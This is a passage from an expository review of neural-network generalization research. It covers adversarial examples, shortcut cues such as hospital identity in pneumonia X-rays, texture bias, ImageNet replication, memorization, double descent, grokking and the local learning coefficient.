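$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

One attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, each in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, a network that had classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

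Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a network computes a score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ from 150,000 pixel values, and every weight has size 0.01. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.007 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score rises by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}000 = 10.5$. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. A network can therefore be stable under random noise but still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by the same amount. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

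That leaves open why training produces weights an attacker can exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the weights respond to real patterns in the data. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $\varphi$ be any function that turns a picture into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

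$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone could support generalization, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, nearly all of the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labeled test pictures.

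In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every altered dog image was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible dogs would classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned from patterns that people do not notice but that also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

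Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary pictures. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that non-robust features exist and explains why many adversarial examples transfer between networks, but some adversarial examples don't depend on those features.

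The main defense, adversarial training, replaces training pictures with the altered versions that the network gets most wrong. Progress has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, a record at the time. People reach only about 90%, partly because some attacks change a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

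### The hospital in the X-ray

A classifier can rely on the wrong pattern even when nobody attacks it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health, and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, Indiana University.

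Another network, trained to name the hospital system, was right more than 99.9% of the time. This information was valuable because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. Imagine a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and $q$ the share of X-rays without pneumonia that do. Counting ties as half,

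$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it reached an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the same two sources. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. A rule that looks only at where an X-ray came from should therefore reach an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. This makes the network's 0.931 much weaker evidence that it had learned to recognize pneumonia.

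A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia detector did so. The best evidence that it did is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues resampled the data to vary how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospital systems. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one system as in the other, the detector's score rose on new X-rays from those systems but not on X-rays from Indiana. This is what one would expect if the detector had learned to use the hospital as a cue, which would not help it at a third hospital.

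### A second ImageNet test set

Researchers had compared their models on the same ImageNet test pictures for years, which can inflate the best scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) checked for this by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting candidates from the photo site Flickr and asking paid online workers whether each one showed the intended class.

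"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing classifiers on new images collected by closely following the original datasets' procedures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, with the best model falling from 82.9% to about 72%. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points.

Models largely kept their ranking on the new ImageNet test, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old test pictures, the newest models should have gained on the old set without gaining on the new one, and the ranking should have changed. The progress was therefore real, although scores dropped even on a close copy of the original test.

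Much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from how Recht and colleagues chose the pictures. They tried to match the new test set to the original on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. When they kept only the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, models did slightly better than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on luck. Suppose an ImageNet picture and a Flickr candidate both score 80%. Flickr candidates had lower selection frequencies on average, so the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be inflated by luck, and its true frequency is probably lower. Matching on measured frequencies therefore made the new set harder.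 Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A as hard as they could without altering any picture. They picked 200 ImageNet classes that are difficult to confuse, so that any error would be glaring, and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, and then selected clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network test, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the dataset, which has 7,500 pictures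 in all.

DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the selection, got about 2% of them right. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, an estimate based on their own graduate students. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, they described several kinds of error:

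| Kind of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stretching a class too far | Calling bicycles and circles tricycles, or metal a sundial |
| Relying on color and texture | Misclassified dragonflies |
| Relying on things that often appear nearby | Snow for a shovel, a feeder for a hummingbird, a dumpster for a garbage truck |
| Erratic answers to similar pictures | A swimming alligator becomes a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel |

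The 2% is a poor guide to how often classifiers fail in everyday use, because the filter removed the photographs that ResNet-50 could recognize in at least one crop, including 89% of the dragonflies. But other networks also misclassified the pictures chosen to defeat ResNet-50, which means the networks had weaknesses in common. Of the usual remedies, adversarial training lowered accuracy, and ten times as much training data raised it by less than ten percentage points. Changes to the architecture helped more.

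### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The dragonfly errors fit the texture hypothesis, the idea that a network relies more on surface patterns such as fur than on the outline of the whole animal. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) had tested this idea directly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which dominated image recognition at the time. Many researchers assumed that these networks recognized objects by shape, and there was evidence for this. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) had found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and can predict people's judgments of it.

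In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape and texture agree, so a correct answer can't show which one the network used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used an image-editing method called style transfer to make 1,280 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes others, including a bear made of aluminum cans. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture:

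| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer gave any clue to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under many kinds of image noise that were absent from its training data. Given five guesses per picture, it was right on 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, while a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures was right on only 16.4% of stylized ones.

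A network that can only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide cannot detect overall shape, yet it reached 70% accuracy on ImageNet when allowed five guesses per image. On stylized pictures, it reached only 10%, even after training on them. This suggests that ordinary training leads networks to rely on texture because texture is nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias is built into the architecture of convolutional networks that pass information in one direction only, and that more data will not remove it. The stylized ResNet-50 counts against this view because it had the same architecture as the texture-biased one. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that altering the training pictures, such as by blurring them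 or distorting their colors, made networks rely more on shape. Kayyam can reasonably reply, as critics of the measure do, that a high shape bias is not the same as good perception of shape.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either shape or texture, so it leaves out all other answers. A network that answers by shape on 72 of 100 pictures and by texture on 18 has a shape bias of 80%, but so does one that answers by shape on 8, by texture on 2, and gets the other 90 wrong. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also objects that the test makes shape and texture conflict, when a good observer can use both. It proposes a score based on pairs of pictures that arrange the same local pieces into two different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both objects, which it cannot do from the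 pieces alone. This separates two findings that seemed to conflict. Kubilius and colleagues showed that networks represent something about shape, while the cue-conflict pictures showed which cue networks rely on when they have a choice.

### Newer models

The gap has narrowed or closed on several of these tests. The biggest change came with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet score. CLIP reached that score without training on the ImageNet training set.

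| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The rebuilt test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

By 2025 a model of the same family had scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, above the estimate for people (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, *Perception Encoder*). Shape bias has also risen. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for its largest model.

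It is less clear that models like CLIP generalize better in the strict sense, because their training pictures from the web include sketches and odd photographs, so a test that was out-of-distribution for ResNet-101 may not be for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP models on large sets of web pictures from which they had removed drawings and other renditions. They concluded that examples of the test styles in the training data account for a significant part of CLIP's success. This hardly matters to someone who wants a working classifier, but it matters for the study of how networks learn, because it means that part of the improvement came from widening the training distribution $P$ until it covered the test distribution $Q$.

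People still recognize objects better than networks do when texture is removed altogether. In an *iScience* paper published in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the overall shape. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Networks sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles, according to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen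 undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*.

The silhouette test is better than the cue-conflict test in one respect, because it measures how well a network does with shape alone, without misleading texture competing for the answer. But matching people in every condition is a demanding standard, and a network could miss it while recognizing most silhouettes. Besides texture, a silhouette removes shading and inner contours. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that both also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints.

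Networks trained on more pictures seem to recognize objects better from broken outlines. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe testing 50 people and 1,038 networks on recognizing objects, such as bananas and shovels, from fragmented outlines. People stayed accurate even when the outlines were heavily fragmented. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that most networks were near chance and that only those trained on around 5 billion pictures began to approach human performance. This is evidence against a general claim that more data cannot help networks, though a person sees far fewer than 5 billion labeled pictures.

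The kind of training may matter as much as the amount. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks trained on sequences of views of a scene, together with information about the observer's movement. These networks were the first to match human accuracy in the paper's experiments on three-dimensional shape. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) found a similar result using videos that disrupted the appearance of objects but preserved their motion. People still managed, but most video recognition models did poorly. Models trained to predict how a scene develops generalized well.

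Researchers at the University of Auckland gave clinical tests of vision to three general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The senior researcher, Katherine Storrs, calls the systems "excellent at recognising objects" but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes (*Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, University of Auckland, 2026).

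## Memorization and the course of training, 2017 to 2026

The classifiers that failed on sketches and at unfamiliar hospitals still did well on new images from the same sources as their training data. That success needs explaining too, because a large network can fit its training set without learning anything that helps it on new data. Researchers began to study this by tracking what a network learns at each stage of training, instead of testing only the finished model.

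### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 training pictures after replacing each picture's label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. These labels followed no rule that could help with new pictures. The scores below come from networks trained without any extra measures against overfitting.

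| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network reached zero training error $\hat R_S$ on both true and random labels, but its generalization gap $R_P - \hat R_S$ rose from 0.14 with true labels to 0.90 with random ones. The network, its number of weights, the training procedure and the pictures were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain by itself why the gap is small on true labels. Training on random labels didn't take much longer. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

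The classical guarantee of a small gap holds only for learners of limited flexibility. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, such a learner should have a high training error on random labels, and the networks had almost none. One standard measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is nearly the same experiment in mathematical form:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

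Each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the expression gives the average score of the best-fitting function $f$ that the network can express. If the network can fit any set of labels, the value is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the classical bounds vacuous.

Another candidate was regularization, meaning measures that discourage overfitting. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and randomly cropped training pictures, and 85.75% with neither. Regularization helped, but the network generalized fairly well without it.

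Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that a network that can memorize everything does not necessarily do so on real data. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. During training, accuracy on correctly labeled validation pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. They also trained a network for one pass through the training data from 100 different starting points. On real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Random examples differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

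The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* uses gradients to explain why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. If 80 of 100 cat pictures are labeled "cat" and the other 20 have assorted wrong labels, the gradients from the 80 point in roughly the same direction, while those from the 20 partly cancel. The network therefore first learns to answer "cat" for all 100, and needs many more updates to learn the 20 wrong labels.

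This means that part of the explanation lies in the data, not just the network. Arpit and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why networks that can fit noise find general solutions on real data. Networks tend to learn easy patterns first, a preference researchers call simplicity bias, but this doesn't favor the intended pattern. In pictures of cows, for example, the grass in the background is often an easy pattern too. A network can even learn something about pictures from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn real labels later, though under other conditions it hurts.

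### Double descent

The textbook curve of test error against model size is U-shaped, because models with too few weights underfit and models with too many overfit. A smaller network might therefore seem safer than a large one that can memorize.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve of test error against model size to much larger models and named the result double descent. Test error peaks at about the size where a model can only just fit every training example, then falls again in larger models, sometimes below its first low point. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. The same pattern can appear as a single network trains for more epochs.

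Fitting a linear formula to noisy data shows where the peak comes from. With 100 weights and 100 examples, exactly one setting of the weights fits all the examples, noise included, and it may require huge weights. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest weights. For $d$ weights, $n$ examples, independent normally distributed inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the training answers adds this much to the expected test error:

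$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \ \text{if } n<d-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \ \text{if } n>d+1$$

With $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$:

| Training examples | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

So going from 50 examples to 90 makes this part of the error about ten times as large. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case. With fewer examples than weights, the data also leave part of the true rule undetermined, which adds a second error that shrinks as examples are added. The first formula also shows the second descent. If $n$ stays at 100 and $d$ grows to 1,000, the error added by noise drops to 0.1.

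Double descent is not peculiar to neural networks, because a linear formula also shows it, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues. That paper traces the effect back about three decades. The peak is also easy to avoid. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), it is most prominent when some labels are wrong, and it shrinks with early stopping, which ends training once validation scores stop improving. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that suitable regularization should remove it, which may be why it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent refutes the rule that a model should have fewer weights than examples, but engineers seldom encounter it in practice.

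### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described a model that recovered almost completely from overfitting, long after it had fit its training data perfectly. Early stopping is based on the assumption that this will not happen. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, so 50 + 60 = 13. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size. It is trained on a random selection of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums and must fill in the rest.

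Researchers trained small transformers on addition and many other operations. In the best-known run, they trained a model on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000 and was not nearly perfect until close to step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

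The delay depends on the amount of data. For one operation, when 25% to 30% of the table was available for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, because larger shares remove the delay. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues memorized up to 95% of the table and still failed on the rest within the time allowed.

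Weight decay had the largest effect of the training methods they compared, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. In its simplest form it changes the update rule to

$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. At the common settings $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that the gradient does not keep up loses about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay is not strictly necessary, though. Power and colleagues left it out of the famous run to emphasize how late generalization can come.

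### How a network adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network does after it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted all its training pairs, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

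The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the task with a clock that has seven positions. On such a clock, moving four positions forward from 5 ends at 2, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7.

1. The network turns each number into an angle, with $w = 360°/7 \approx 51.4°$ per step. So 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine: (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
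2. It combines them using the identity $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$, and a similar one for the sine. Here the cosine is $0.20 - 0.42 = -0.22$, which belongs to the angle 102.9°, two steps around the clock.
3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
4. It repeats the calculation with other step sizes, called frequencies, adds up the results for each $c$, and picks the answer with the highest total.

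| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Steps of 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 positions, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies.

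Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence that this network worked this way, but other networks may not. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

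Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers went back through the training run and tracked them with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
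|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Training loss and excluded loss fell, and test loss stayed high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Training and test loss were flat, while excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss dropped suddenly, and the weights shrank sharply |

The general method was therefore growing for thousands of epochs while test accuracy hardly moved, because the memorized answers were still interfering with it. Both methods fit the training pairs, but the general one uses smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removes the memorized answers. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. It is less clear why the division run grokked without weight decay. Power and colleagues computed each update from a random part of the data, and the resulting noise may have helped, as they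 found such noise does.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives further evidence of hidden progress. Multilayer perceptrons trained on modular addition with many wrong labels scored only 0.40%, but idealized networks built from the angles inside them scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This may somewhat overstate what the original networks had learned, because the researchers supplied the form of the algorithm.

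The progress measures are seriously limited because computing them requires the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. A measure in *Less is More* (2025) can be computed without knowing the final algorithm. It estimates how many dimensions the network's internal representations of its training data occupy locally. On modular addition, this number dropped significantly in the runs that grokked, so it can signal generalization without a test set.

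### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general measure of what kind of solution a network has found. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. The idea is to ask how much room there is to change the weights without making the loss much worse. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

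$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of weight decay.)

If a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with loss at most $\epsilon$ form a disk of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight is redundant and the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In general, a model with $d$ weights and no redundancy has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundancy lowers it. Roughly, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. A general rule should require fewer precisely set weights than a memorized table.

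The theory uses $\lambda$ to say which solution a learner will prefer. For $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, favors the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

A crude solution might have loss 0.01 and $\lambda = 10$, and an exact one loss 0 and $\lambda = 100$. With 10,000 examples, $F$ is about 192 for the crude solution and 921 for the exact one, so the crude one wins. With a million examples, the values are about 10,138 and 1,382, so the exact one wins. Between solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ wins, which *Patterning* (2026) calls the principle of internal model selection. This is a theory of inductive bias for Bayesian learners. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that the theory is best understood for these learners,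 whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

Measurements give the coefficient some support. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a carry-over from earlier updates) gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even where most training losses had reached almost zero. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its coefficient ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is a perfect fit). They caution that the estimates are sensitive to settings and that nobody knows the true values for models this large.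 *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, even for networks with three layers.

Predicting events in training has been less successful. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the change in $F$ between memorizing and generalizing would predict the length of the delay. The relationship had the expected direction but was weak. In a second type of toy network, its direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so that test was inconclusive. In a side comparison of two architectures, the memorizing network had the lower coefficient, so a low value is not a reliable sign of a general solution.

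None of these experiments predicted a failure under distribution shift. The coefficient depends on the loss on the training distribution, where the rule that detects grass does as well as the rule that detects cows. If the grass rule is simpler for a network, its coefficient will be lower, and under the theory the network would be more likely to learn it.

### Stories told afterwards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants theories that can make such predictions. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, describes most explanations of how language models fail out of distribution as "post-hoc stories", for example that a model relied on a brittle shortcut. A quantitative theory could have predicted the failure. AISI asks for the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable result of training. It also asks whether measures like the local learning coefficient,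 taken during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty.

The complaint is fair for much of the evidence from image classifiers, where researchers usually found the failure before they identified the cue. Grokking is a simple setting, but it doesn't meet the request. Its held-out sums are a random sample of the same table, so the failure it shows is overfitting on an in-distribution test. Marcus's copying test comes closer, because researchers can predict the failure from the gradient before training the network. But that network is very small, and nobody has a comparable calculation for a large language model.

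### From toy networks to language models

Most language models train on each pretraining text about once, while the networks that grok train on the same few thousand sums thousands of times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering.

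They report "local" grokking rather than the sudden, model-wide jump seen in the toy networks. Different groups of text reached a low loss at different times, and scores on related test questions improved later. This delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

This is weaker evidence than the name suggests. A model can have low loss on a text without having memorized it, and Li and colleagues note that the loss can settle before the model has seen the later data. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself produces some of the jump in each group. The delays may well be real, but they could simply mean that answering questions takes more learning than predicting the related text.

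Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking hardly occurs outside small algorithmic datasets. They cite *Faith and Fate*, whose very long training run on multiplication produced no grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) did produce grokking on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required greatly inflated starting weights. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) turns steady learning into grokking by changing only the scale of the starting weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking weakens even within modular addition when there are more numbers to add. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, so it doesn't require a neural network.

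So the long delay probably does not carry over to ordinary pretraining. There is a stronger case that hidden progress does, because a test score can miss gradual change inside any model, and scores can also fall and recover during long fine-tuning. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model was still expanding its representations late in training and appears undertrained. The Pythia models were trained on only 7.5% as much text as a newer model in the same paper. The close link between compression and the local learning coefficient was observed in Pythia models, so it may not hold for models trained much longer.

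Memorization can also be a deliberate first step in training. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes making language models memorize facts and then fine-tuning them on what the facts mean, so that they generalize from the memorized data. The fine-tuning supplies new information about meaning, whereas a grokking network gets no new information after it has fitted its training set.

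## Shortcuts and why networks prefer them, 2018 to 2026

An in-distribution test exposes a network that has only memorized its training set, but not one that detects grass instead of cows. By 2020 researchers knew of many such failures but had mostly studied them separately. Geirhos and colleagues then proposed that many of them are the same failure, in which the network learns a rule that is good enough for the benchmark but isn't the one its designers intended. Besides the cows and the hospital cue in X-rays, they included the texture bias of image classifiers, at least part of the problem of adversarial examples, and an Amazon hiring tool that favored men. Removing applicants' names did not fix the tool, because the names of women's colleges still indicated gender.

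### Stars and moons

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates shortcuts with a task simple enough to list the rules a network might learn. Each of 4,000 training pictures contains a star or a moon. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons are always in the other two. A network can therefore sort the pictures by shape or by location. It can also count white pixels, because the moons are smaller.

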